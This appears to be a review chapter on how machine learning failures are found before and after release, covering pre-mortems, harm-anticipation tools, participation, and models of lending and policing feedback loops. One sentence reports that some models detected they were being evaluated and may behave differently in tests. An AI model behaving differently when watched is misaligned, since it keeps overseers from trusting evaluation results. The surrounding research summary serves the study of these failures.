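# Studying Failures of Deployed Machine Learning Systems Before and After Release

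## What counts as a failure and why testing misses some

A machine learning system is a computer program that works from patterns in past data instead of rules written by a programmer. Lenders use such systems to judge loan applications, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and the same technique underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers test their systems before release, often at length, yet some systems pass and then fail in use. They may behave in odd ways that nobody intended, or treat one group of people slightly worse than another, month after month, until the difference is large. Researchers have several methods for finding such failures, some of which work while a system is still being designed and others only years after release. The value of the early methods depends on how well they predict what the later ones find.

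A deployed system consists of a model, the product around it, the people who work with it and the procedures they follow. Failures can start in any of these, so testing the model alone can miss many of them.

### From data to release

Suresh (2023), in *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, sets out the usual steps using an imagined loan-approval system. The team first decides whose records to collect. It might choose everyone in a state, or only people who have applied for loans before. For each person it gathers features, such as income, occupation and debts, and a label, which is the answer the system should give. The label might be whether the person repaid an earlier loan.

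Suppose the team has 1,000 records. It might use 600 for training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The team tries several versions of the model and compares them on another 100 records, the validation set. It runs the model on the last 300, the held-out test set, only after choosing a version. The team keeps the three sets separate because a model can do well on its training records just by learning quirks specific to them. The test score is therefore a fair estimate of how the model will do on new records, provided they are of the same kind as the old ones.

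Overall accuracy is also an average, so it can hide a high error rate in a small group. In a test set of 300 people, a group that makes up 5% has 15 members. A model that gets five of them wrong loses less than two percentage points of overall accuracy.

After the test, people make a series of decisions that the 300 records provide little information about. The model produces a score between 0 and 1, so somebody has to choose the cut-off for a refusal. Applicants mind most about wrongful refusals and lenders about loans that go bad, and moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. Somebody also designs the screen that a loan officer will read, and perhaps a way for applicants to appeal. Once the system goes live, the people it handles may not resemble the people in the sample, as Suresh points out.

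Human-centred design adds questions about people at each of these steps. In *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor (2022) describes human-centred machine learning as a set of practices that give human and social concerns the same weight as technical innovation. The first practice is to ask whether machine learning is the right approach. Chancellor gives the example of a filter that spares content moderators from seeing graphic posts about mental health. The filter might work as designed but leave the moderators with the same unsafe working conditions. In many projects, nobody asks the people affected what they would want. Another practice is to consider people other than the user. The obvious user of a face recognition camera at an airport is the customs agent, but the camera also scans people walking through the background, and its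 training data contains the faces of people who may never have agreed to be included.

### Following a design into use

In *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Chancellor argues that technologists should follow their designs "into the messiness of the world" after release and watch how people deal with failures, both "unintended quirks" and "more insidious long-term inequalities". The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2022, some months before ChatGPT, and later in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

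A sociotechnical failure lies in how a system interacts with its social setting, and performance scores alone do not show it. Chancellor's example is a language system that handles African-American Vernacular English poorly. Part of the failure is technical, since the system mishandles certain speech patterns, but part is that its builders did not treat the dialect as a priority.

A study of failure, on this account, should establish what failed and why, who is affected and how, and how those people cope with the failure or work around it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from Idaho, where in 2011 the state set out to build a formula that would cap public assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The builders had to throw out two thirds of their records because of entry errors and figures that made no sense,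 and they went ahead with the rest. An error rate might have captured this problem, but not what followed. The people affected saw sudden, drastic cuts to their allowances. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, a civil rights group, asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, it was told that this was a trade secret, and it took a class action to get the formula disclosed. The staff who reviewed appeals did not help, because they felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

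Chancellor's interest in breakdown comes from Steven Jackson, an information scientist at Cornell University. In *Rethinking Repair*, Jackson (2014) argued that scholars of technology spend too much time on invention and too little on maintenance. When a tool that people had stopped noticing breaks, they see the labour and arrangements that kept it working, and Jackson asks whether the person who fixes it may know things that neither its designer nor its user knows. *Data Repair* (2026) traces this view to earlier fieldwork that supports it, citing Lucy Suchman's study of photocopiers, where breakdowns forced people to abandon the formal plan and improvise, and Julian Orr's study of Xerox technicians, who passed on what they knew about faults through "war stories". More recently, in *Working Relations*, Jackson (2026) has emphasised a thing's long-term use over its initial design.

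Good repair hides failures from anyone trying to detect them. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Fox and colleagues observed and interviewed workers at two sites of waste labour. They coined "patchwork" for the human effort that fills the gap between what an AI system supposedly does and what it actually does. Where workers calibrate and troubleshoot all day, the output may look fine, and an observer who sees only the output will credit the machine.

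Chancellor's proposal lacks detail as a research programme. It gives no worked example of a quirk, and it does not specify how long to follow a system, who should pay for this or what to count. It is still useful because it identifies two targets that need rather different methods.

### Broken systems, quirks and slow-moving inequities

Some systems do not do their stated task. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm, meant to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One person it flagged had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji and colleagues drew on a repository of over 800 incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals, and kept the 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had caused the reported harm. They sorted the causes into impossible tasks (such as predicting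 criminality from a face), engineering mistakes, failures that appear only after deployment, and false or inflated claims by sellers. Because the collection depends on press attention, it cannot show how common each cause is, but it does support their main complaint that people debating AI ethics tend to assume the product works.

Ordinary testing should catch many of these failures, but projects sometimes continue even when it does. New York's transit authority went ahead with its face recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

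A quirk, by contrast, is an unintended regularity in a system's behaviour, such as ChatGPT's habit of bringing up goblins. It may be harmless or harmful, and the system may still do its job well. Even a frequent quirk can go unmeasured, mainly because tests measure what their designers thought of in advance. A correct answer gets full marks whether or not it mentions a goblin. Small tests can also miss rare quirks. If a chatbot drops the same irrelevant word into one reply in 2,000, a test of 300 replies has an 86% chance of containing no instance of it, while a service that sends ten million replies a day will produce the word about 5,000 times a day. Each affected user sees one strange reply and cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern.

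A slow-moving inequity is an unequal effect on groups of people that becomes large or visible only after long use or many decisions. Suresh describes factories that measure the quality of workers' work by counting their errors. If managers watch one site more closely, they find more errors there, and the higher count gives them a reason to watch it even more closely. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or the world that its later inputs come from. The counts are accurate, but they make the workers at the watched site look worse every year, even though those workers may be no worse than anyone else.

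It is usually easy to name the quantity that would reveal an inequity, but people miss the inequity because it grows slowly. For example, a lender might approve half the applicants in each of two equally qualified groups, and the approval rate for one group might then fall by 0.2 percentage points a month. With 1,000 applicants from each group every month, chance alone shifts the gap between them by about 2.2 points (one standard error), more than ten times the real change. A manager who compares each month with the last will not see the decline. After three years the gap is 7.2 points, which is large enough to show in a single month's figures if the lender has recorded each applicant's group and somebody checks.

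A quirk can become an inequity. For example, a model may have a quirk of scoring a certain phrase highly for no good reason. If the model is used to rank job applications and one group uses the phrase more than another, it will unfairly favor that group.

### Why a passed test does not settle the matter

Few specialists now dispute that testing before release leaves gaps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes such tests as valuable but notes that they mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a single test run shows only a sample of what a system may do. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. The *International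 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between results in controlled settings and performance in the world. This gap has at least five sources.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. A model built on data from Boston may do badly in Indianapolis. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh cites work in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did markedly worse on some kinds of picture from under-sampled countries such as Pakistan. Similarly, in one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, language models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Developers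 can test for a shift they foresee, and in that sense this is the easiest of the five to address.

**A poor proxy** is harder to catch because the test data usually contain it too. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quantity of interest, as when a hospital system uses health spending to represent health need. If the training and test labels both record the wrong quantity, a high score shows only that the model predicts that quantity well. Suresh illustrates this with two imagined colleagues. One builds a heart attack detector that misses more cases in women, and reduces the problem by adding records of female patients. The other builds a model that rates female job candidates too low, but adding records of women doesn't help because the labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings carry the same prejudice.

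**The surrounding work** determines what an output leads to. Developers design risk scores for criminal courts to estimate whether a person will offend again, but courts may use the scores to help set the length of a sentence, which nobody tested them for. Even when people use a system as intended, its accuracy alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the system will perform together, according to a study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Users' own impressions are also unreliable. The same report describes experienced programmers who believed AI was speeding them up when it had slowed them by 19% on complex tasks. Coding tools have improved a great deal since, but that does not make self-assessment more trustworthy.

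**People adapt to the system**, which changes its inputs. Face recognition depends heavily on the quality of the picture an officer submits. According to documents that Raji and colleagues cite, police in Las Vegas used "non-suitable" pictures in almost half of their searches in one year, which greatly raised the chance of a false match. A vendor could have correctly measured the software's accuracy on good photographs and still not have known how it would perform in that department.

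**Time** is the remaining reason testing misses failures, and the decisive one for inequities that develop slowly. Populations change, companies update their models, and feedback loops need many rounds to produce a visible difference, so the inequity may not exist yet at the time of the test. At most, the test can reveal a mechanism that might produce it later. That result is a forecast that somebody has to check against later records.

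Those later records do not appear by themselves. Rao and colleagues held three workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They found a lack of trusted standards for monitoring systems after release, and they list the capture of feedback loops between people and AI among the unsolved problems. Waiting for release therefore swaps one set of blind spots for another. The main kinds of evidence differ in when they become available and in what they let an observer see:

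| Kind of evidence | When it is available | What it observes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design exercises | Before anything exists to test | Failures that the participants can imagine |
| Mathematical models and simulations | Before release, or later to explain a finding | How an assumed mechanism plays out over many rounds |
| Tests of a working model | Once a model runs | Outputs on inputs that the testers chose |
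| Trials with people and in live settings | Shortly before full release | How people respond to the system, or how it handles live cases |
| Fieldwork | Once people use the system in their work | Daily practice, including workarounds |
| Outcome records and repeated audits | Months or years after release | Decisions and their results, group by group where the records allow it |
| Company investigations | After a habit attracts attention | Changes between model versions and their causes in training |
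| Conversation records | From the first day of use | What users ask and what the system replies |
| User reports and incident databases | After somebody notices a problem | Events that people recognised as failures and chose to report |

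## Design exercises before anything is built

A team can ask how an idea might fail, and whom the failure would hurt, before it has a system whose error rate it can measure. Changing the plan takes little work at this stage because nobody has collected data or promised a launch date. The exercises range from an hour's conversation to using software that searches records of past incidents.

### The pre-mortem

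In a pre-mortem, the members of a team assume that their project has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, presented it as a way to draw out doubts that people often keep to themselves when the leader of an ordinary review asks what might go wrong. The leader of a pre-mortem announces that the project has failed spectacularly and asks for the reasons, so anyone who voices a doubt is doing what the leader asked.

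The team first hears the plan, then an announcement that it has failed. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason for the failure, including those that would normally be impolitic to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete. The manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018) adds a useful step, in which the team describes the failure before looking for its causes. *Designing Machine Learning*, a set of teaching slides, adapts the exercise to systems such as credit scorers and recommenders for human resources departments. Groups draw arrows between related causes, name five kinds of people with a stake in the system, and ask whether the system respected, exploited or ignored their needs.

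In the imagined loan-approval system, again, the leader says that three years have passed and the lender has withdrawn the system after complaints from one district. The team writes a history in which approvals in the district fell slightly every month, loan officers stopped reading applications with low scores, and nobody compared districts until a newspaper did. The team then traces the causes. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so every drop in approvals left fewer repayment records from the district, and each new version of the model had less evidence of good borrowers there. Finally, the team changes the design, perhaps by recording approvals by district from the first day, lending to a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off to keep collecting repayment records, and giving a named person the authority to suspend the system.

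One of Klein's own cases concerned software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. People on the team knew about both the problem and the solution, and the exercise got them to share what they knew. It helps less with failures that no participant suspects, which include most quirks.

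There is less evidence for the pre-mortem than its popularity suggests. Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which found that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to identify reasons for outcomes by 30%. *The premortem*, an online teaching text, summarises a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues with 178 students in five conditions, where the pre-mortem reduced confidence in a plan more than the alternatives did. Lower confidence may help an overconfident team, but people can also lose confidence by imagining the wrong failures, and the experiment did not check whether the failures they foresaw would have happened.

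### Comparing what a task needs with what a model can do

Some ideas need a better model than anyone can realistically build. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) propose looking for this gap between required and achievable performance before development begins. Moderate-quality speech recognition is good enough for voicemail because the reader can usually guess the garbled words, but a court transcript needs exact wording. They define performance as how well a system meets a human need, which can differ from its accuracy. For example, accurate predictions may be useless to a social worker who needs to know something else.

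The researchers began with 478 cases of harm from two incident databases and from published lists of harms. They left out deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, to focus on systems that did harm when used as intended. They then merged similar incidents, so that two publishers whose language models had written misleading articles, for example, would count as one case. This left 261 harm cases, to which they added about 64 widely used applications, such as Siri, and 449 industry case studies collected by the company Evidently AI. The paper's introduction describes all 774 as cases of harm, although only about a third are.

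Five researchers labelled the cases with as many possible causes as they could think of, then sorted the labels in weekly meetings over a year. About 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers gave feedback. The work produced seven three-by-three grids, or matrices, with colours marking the riskier squares. The first three in the table below are for the main judgements, and the other four help a team decide where an idea belongs on those three.

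| Matrix | What the team compares |
| --- | --- |
| Required performance | The performance the model will probably reach, and the minimum the task needs |
| Disparate performance | The likely gap in performance between groups, and how important it is to avoid one |
| Cost of errors | The performance the model will probably reach, and how serious its errors would be |
| Data quality | The quality of the available data, and how well the task tolerates poor data |
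| Model unobservables | The importance of factors missing from the data, and their likely effect on performance |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors, and how readily they tolerate them |
| Error detection and mitigation | How easy errors are to notice, and how much work it takes to deal with them |

A team starts by writing down the action, the inference and the data its idea involves. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, for example, helps hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports of child maltreatment. The action is deciding whether to investigate a report, the inference is the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years, and the data are public administrative records.

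Saxena and colleagues next set the minimum performance at "excellent", because a false alarm can separate a family unjustly and a missed case can end in a child's death. They then use the supporting matrices to estimate how well the model can perform. The records are sparse, often out of date and reflect the biases of past caseworkers. They are also inconsistent over time, because a change to state law at the end of 2014 widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse. Entry into foster care is a proxy for long-term maltreatment, while the hotline worker wants to know whether the child is safe now. Excellent performance seems unattainable, so the idea falls in a high-risk square.

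The county later introduced Hello Baby, which uses similar records to predict whether a newborn will enter foster care by age three. This time the county uses the prediction to offer families voluntary support. A family flagged by mistake receives information it does not need, and a family the model misses can still use the services open to everyone. Moderate performance is therefore enough, and the idea moves to a safer square without a better model. The method's most practical lesson is that a team can sometimes remove a mismatch by changing what people do with a prediction.

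The researchers examined two more pairs. Gizmodo's publisher had a bot that wrote entertainment articles and published them without human review, and readers found many errors in a list of *Star Wars* films and shows. The language-learning company Duolingo used a language model to draft exercises, and its teaching experts might keep three out of ten sentences. The last pair was two Thomson Reuters products. CLEAR flags suspicious financial transactions, which a professional can then review. Fraud Detect applied the same idea to public benefits, using much worse data, and according to the researchers it left about 600,000 people in California without essential services.

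All six verdicts rely on hindsight. Saxena and colleagues built the matrices from known harms and then demonstrated them on systems whose records they already knew. They argue that a team could have foreseen the Allegheny tool's problems before building it. That may be true, but people who know an outcome tend to find it obvious. Nobody has tested whether the matrices predict new harms. A fair test would have people who did not know the outcomes apply the matrices to a set of ideas, including some that looked dangerous but turned out well.

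Two of the placements show where the method could mislead. Estimates of what a model can do go out of date quickly. The paper treats working out the release order and story order of *Star Wars* as beyond language models, but current ones do it with little trouble. A team that relied on that estimate would have rejected the idea for a reason that soon stopped being true. The Duolingo system counts as the safer design in its pair, yet the paper also reports that the company laid off 10% of its contractors because it brought in AI. Losing work because a system performs well enough is not a mismatch, so the method has no square for it.

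### Choosing among several ideas

The matrices assess one idea at a time, but a company usually has several to choose from. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, studied that choice. They recruited 15 professionals with at least two years' experience of AI work and put them in four teams. Each team played the staff of a fictional education company and sorted six ideas in a 90-minute online workshop.

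Each idea came on a card that listed who would pay for, use and run the system, who else it would affect, and what data it needed. Participants first worked alone, answering 15 questions with high, medium or low. The questions covered whether people would want the product and whether the company could build and afford it, with questions about harm mixed in. Each team then compared its members' answers and placed the ideas on a chart of risk against benefit.

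All four teams rated the same two ideas high risk and low benefit. One was a system for evaluating teachers from classroom video, test scores and student ratings. The other was an exam proctor that would track students' faces, eyes and posture for signs of cheating. Participants doubted that anyone could define cheating well enough to label the data, and pointed out that nervous behaviour varies with cultural background. The teams mostly rated an AI career counsellor and a programming tutor low risk and high benefit. They agreed quickly about risk but argued longer about benefit, often asking who would receive it.

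The four teams' agreement is encouraging, but they could all be wrong. Jung and colleagues drew inspiration for the high-risk ideas from an incident database, so participants may have recognised well-known controversies. Participants were also judging other people's ideas in newly formed teams. Someone who has spent months promoting an exam-proctoring system might rate it differently. The researchers did not follow any of the ideas into use.

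In interviews afterwards, most participants said they had no part in deciding what new products their employers made. Those who did said that board members or investors often overruled them in favour of ambitious, risky projects. An exercise that correctly identifies a bad idea may make no difference if the participants don't have the power to drop it.

### Software that suggests harms

Pre-mortems and sorting workshops rely on what the participants happen to know. Other researchers have built software to help people identify more possible harms. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions, or prompts, for a language model. Many of these people have no training in anticipating harm. In a preliminary study with ten of them, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms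 while writing prompts.

Farsight finds news reports of AI incidents that are similar in wording or meaning to an application's prompt and displays them beside it. A language model then suggests uses for the application, people each use might affect, and ways it might hurt them. The user can edit these suggestions in a branching diagram. Farsight Lite is a simpler version without the diagram.

To evaluate Farsight, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 Google employees. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, possible harms of an email summariser. They then had up to 25 minutes to do the same for a classifier of toxic text, this time with help. Fourteen used Farsight, 14 used Farsight Lite, and 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling exercise with a published list of harm types. Finally, everyone listed harms of an article summariser without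 help. Compared with their first attempt, people who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms, those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more, and those who had used the written guide named 0.14 fewer.

The unaided task is the strongest part of the design. While using the tools, participants could accept harms that the language model had written, so a longer list proved little. Their later gain on the unaided task suggests that they had learned a way of thinking about harms. Think-aloud recordings support this. Before using a tool, most participants began with technical faults, and afterwards more began with who would use the application and for what. But the last task came immediately after they used the tool and involved another summariser, so the study cannot show whether the habit lasted or carried over to very different products.

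It also found no improvement in the quality of the lists. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters for each harm. Average ratings did not change significantly with any tool. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant had suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored the likelihood of this harm 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real improvement or decline in quality.

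### Matching a new product to old incidents

Some participants found the news reports in Farsight irrelevant to their prompts. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) addresses how to decide which past incidents matter for a new product. This is difficult because systems described in similar words can fail in different ways, and a failure in one industry may be relevant to another.

RiskLens draws on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. OpenAI's model GPT-4o describes each of them under eight headings: type of technology, model class, field of application, deployment setting, scale, intended users, mode of interaction and type of output. The program then scores every incident against the new product:

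score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same entry under a heading and 0 otherwise. s measures how similar their descriptions are, the β values are weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Among the headings, the type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178, and the mode of interaction has the smallest, 0.489. If an incident would otherwise score 0.50, its score rises to about 0.76 when its type of technology matches the product's. The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores, along with imagined scenarios for the new product and suggested precautions.

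RiskLens learned its weights from 40,000 pairs of products and incidents that GPT-4o had rated for relevance. Tang and colleagues then tested it on 50 products outside its training data, against a simpler program that compared only the descriptions. GPT-4o judged which program had found the more relevant incident and chose RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86%. For an email marketing product, RiskLens found a case of researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler program found a case of Amazon's Alexa suggesting a dangerous challenge. RiskLens also won 128 of 150 comparisons on products from the following 20 months.

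GPT-4o rated matching by features above matching by wording. But RiskLens had also learned from GPT-4o's ratings, so it was trained to produce results that GPT-4o would rate highly. One of the researchers rated 50 of the comparisons and a second verified those ratings, which matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases. This supports GPT-4o's ratings, but people without a stake in RiskLens would have provided a better check.

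Twenty-one graduate students and researchers also used RiskLens to assess a product. Afterwards they rated their plans for assessing risk more highly on all 11 questions, but there was no comparison group, and people who spend an hour or more improving a plan are likely to think it has improved. They also gave comments, which were more informative than the ratings. They wanted the program to consider vulnerable groups, the law in each country and the safeguards a product already had. Tang and colleagues added 13 headings to cover these, and the share of wins rose to 91%. They had also used the comments to rewrite the judge's instructions, so some of the rise may come from the change in marking.

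### Whether the imagined harms occur

These studies measured confidence, agreement between teams, the length of lists and the preferences of a language model. None of them checked which harms later occurred. A tool that doubles the number of harms on a list may double the number of useful warnings, or it may only add irrelevant ones that make the useful warnings harder to find, and counting cannot distinguish the two. Long lists also had a drawback for several Farsight users, who described anxiety about harms they could do nothing to prevent.

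A direct test would have teams write down specific harms, with dates and probabilities, before building anything. Someone else would later compare the lists with what happened, counting the harms the teams missed as well as those they foresaw. The data behind RiskLens could support a rough version of this test. It contains 9,688 products collected up to October 2024 and 1,688 incidents added after that date. Researchers could look for the older products among the newer incidents and check whether the program's warnings resembled what went wrong. Most small products never attract a reporter, so the absence of a reported incident would prove little.

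A good warning can prevent the harm it describes. If the lender in the earlier example responds to the pre-mortem by continuing to lend to a few applicants below the cut-off, the decline may never happen, and the pre-mortem will look like a false alarm. Checking predictions one by one therefore undervalues the exercises that work best. Researchers could avoid this problem by assigning some projects to do the exercise and others to skip it, then comparing how the finished products fare. They have probably settled for counting because such a comparison would take many projects and several years.

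### Involving the people affected

Several participants in the Farsight study found it hard to imagine other people's lives. One realised they had been thinking from a very American point of view and had not considered that a government might use the application to monitor phones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the people an application may affect should ideally help judge its harms. The other exercises also left out affected people. In the education workshops, the teams decided what teachers would tolerate, though none of the 15 participants had a teaching job. Saxena and colleagues rated Hello Baby as low risk partly because families can decline the offer, but they did not ask families how it feels to receive an unrequested offer from a child welfare agency.

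People who have lived with a similar system can tell a design team things it doesn't know, such as which records are usually wrong or what happens when someone appeals. But inviting them will not necessarily fix the design. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves the public to make a decision look legitimate. They give the example of urban planning, where some cities require workshops before approving a project, but the experts may hold them without taking residents' needs into account.

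Sloane and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between three kinds of participation. Much participation is unpaid or poorly paid work, such as labelling images or solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and people often do it without knowing that they are helping to train a model. A second kind is consultation, in which designers run a short project to ask for opinions and then leave. The third, which Sloane and colleagues call participation as justice, is a long partnership in which the people affected design the system with the technologists. They doubt that companies can do this well, given how companies make money from data.

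Consultation also loses value as a product spreads. Suppose a company designs a benefits system with claimants in one county and then sells it to 50 others. The claimants' advice reflected local records, offices and rules, and repeating the exercise 50 times would remove much of the profit in selling the same product everywhere. Sloane and colleagues expect companies to pay for consultation early on and drop it when they expand, just as the system begins to affect people who were not consulted. They recommend consent and payment for those whose work improves a system, a new consultation design for each setting, and a budget for partnerships that continue as the product grows.

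The arguments for participation rely on examples, not on comparisons of products made with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The objection is strongest against a single workshop whose organisers are free to ignore the result. It is much weaker where the people affected can delay or stop a project, and where they meet the designers again after release and can report harms that neither side had imagined.

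## Mathematical models and simulations of growing inequality

A pre-mortem can produce a scenario in which a lender's approvals in one district fall a little every month. Expressing that scenario as a mathematical model lets anyone check whether the decline follows from the assumptions and how fast it would be. Researchers have used such models mainly to study rules that look fair at release but increase inequality afterwards. Most of this work concerns lending and policing.

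### How an equal lending rate can do harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a single round of lending. A bank lends to members of two groups, each of whom has a credit score, and the researchers calculate how each group's average score changes once the borrowers have repaid or defaulted:

change in a group's mean score = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to them, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score. The sum runs over all possible scores. People the bank refuses add nothing to the sum, because the model assumes that a refusal doesn't change their score.

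In the researchers' simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. Someone who repays with probability p can expect a change of 75p − 150(1 − p), or 225p − 150, which is zero when p is two thirds. On average, a borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying gains 7.5 points, while one with a 0.6 chance loses 15. The loan does harm on average in the second case, even though the person will probably repay it.

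The bank also has a break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it profits only from lending to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and their scores should rise too. Liu and colleagues prove that a bank interested only in profit never lowers a group's average score, provided that the ratio of harm from default to benefit from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower. But a group with few members above 80% gets few loans and falls further behind.

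Two common fairness rules are meant to correct this. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

A small example shows how demographic parity can go wrong. Suppose that in group A, 20% of people have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 30% have a 0.7 chance and 50% have a 0.5 chance. In group B, 90% have a 0.9 chance and 10% have a 0.5 chance. A loan changes the expected score by +52.5, +7.5 or −37.5 points respectively. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would then act as follows:

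| Rule | Loans in A | Change in A's mean score | Loans in B | Change in B's mean score | Growth of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit only | 20% | +10.5 | 90% | +47.25 | 36.75 |
| Equal rates, A is 18% of applicants | 90% | −2.25 | 90% | +47.25 | 49.5 |
| Equal rates, A is 40% of applicants | 50% | +12.75 | 50% | +26.25 | 13.5 |

When group A is small, the bank loses less by making bad loans to A than by giving up good loans to B, so it raises A's approval rate to 90%. When group A is larger, those bad loans would cost too much, so the bank approves 50% of each group. Under the same rule, A's average score falls in the first case and rises in the second. An auditor who compared approval rates on the day of release would find them equal in both cases.

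Liu and colleagues simulated lending using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and this harm disappeared. Equality of opportunity did not lower the average in either case. The researchers prove that it could lower the average in other populations, and that it can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit.

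They also show that a rule that pushes lending up is more likely to help if the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, because such a bank lends too little to begin with. As an alternative to both rules, they suggest that a bank could aim directly at raising the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. The bank would then need a good estimate of Δ(x), which is the weakest part of the model. The scores and repayment rates came from real records, but the 75 points gained for repaying and the 150 lost for defaulting are assumptions. If repayment earned 150 points, the break-even probability would drop from two thirds to one half, and many of the harmful loans would become helpful.

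### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Loans change the people who receive them, but a feedback loop can also distort only the records about people. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Some of those records come from residents' reports. Others come from officers on patrol, who discover crimes only where the software has sent them. This is an example of selective labels, where outcomes are missing because people learn them only for cases they treated in a certain way. The lender's missing repayment records in the pre-mortem are another example.

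In a simple model, two districts have the same true amount of crime, but the police start with 60 records from the first and 40 from the second, perhaps because they used to patrol the first more. If every patrol goes to the district with more records, and each round of patrols adds ten new ones, the first district has 160 of the 200 records after ten rounds. Its share has grown from 60% to 80% although every record is accurate.

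Sending patrols in proportion to the records stops the gap from growing but does not correct it. The first district gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new records, so its expected share of the records stays at 60% however long patrolling continues.

Ensign and colleagues model this process as an urn of balls, with one colour for each district. Each day they draw a ball to choose the district to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if the officer discovers a crime. When the true crime rates are equal, each district's long-run share of patrols is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting records. If two districts start with 60 and 40 records, the first district's share will usually end up within about ten percentage points of 60%. If each starts with one record, every final split is equally likely, so chance discoveries in the first few days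 can permanently determine where patrols go.

The long-run result is more extreme when crime rates differ. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% of the time in the other. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would be split 48 to 52, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the model eventually sends all of them to the second district. This result assumes unlimited time, and the drift is very slow when the rates are this close. In a calculation from the same model, with each district starting with 50 records, the second district's share is only about 65% after 77,000 records, by which time a city would probably have replaced its software.

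The feedback loop runs faster when the difference between areas' crime rates is larger and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, starting from 609 and 379 recorded drug incidents. They assumed true rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, based on estimates of drug use, and gave each record a 1% chance of expiring each day. In proportion to these rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

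Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both districts regardless of where police patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally, and residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, the researchers' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, only about three percentage points too many. A system that relies on reports may therefore have a much milder problem than one that relies on arrests, unless people in some districts are less willing to call the police.

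The researchers also propose a correction in which the police discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often patrols visit. In the example with 60 and 40 records, the police would ignore 60% of what they discover in the first district and 40% of what they discover in the second. If they discovered six incidents in the first district and four in the second, they would keep 2.4 from each. Both districts would then add the same number of records, so the first district's share would fall to about 57% after ten rounds and keep moving towards 50%. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be included in a sample.

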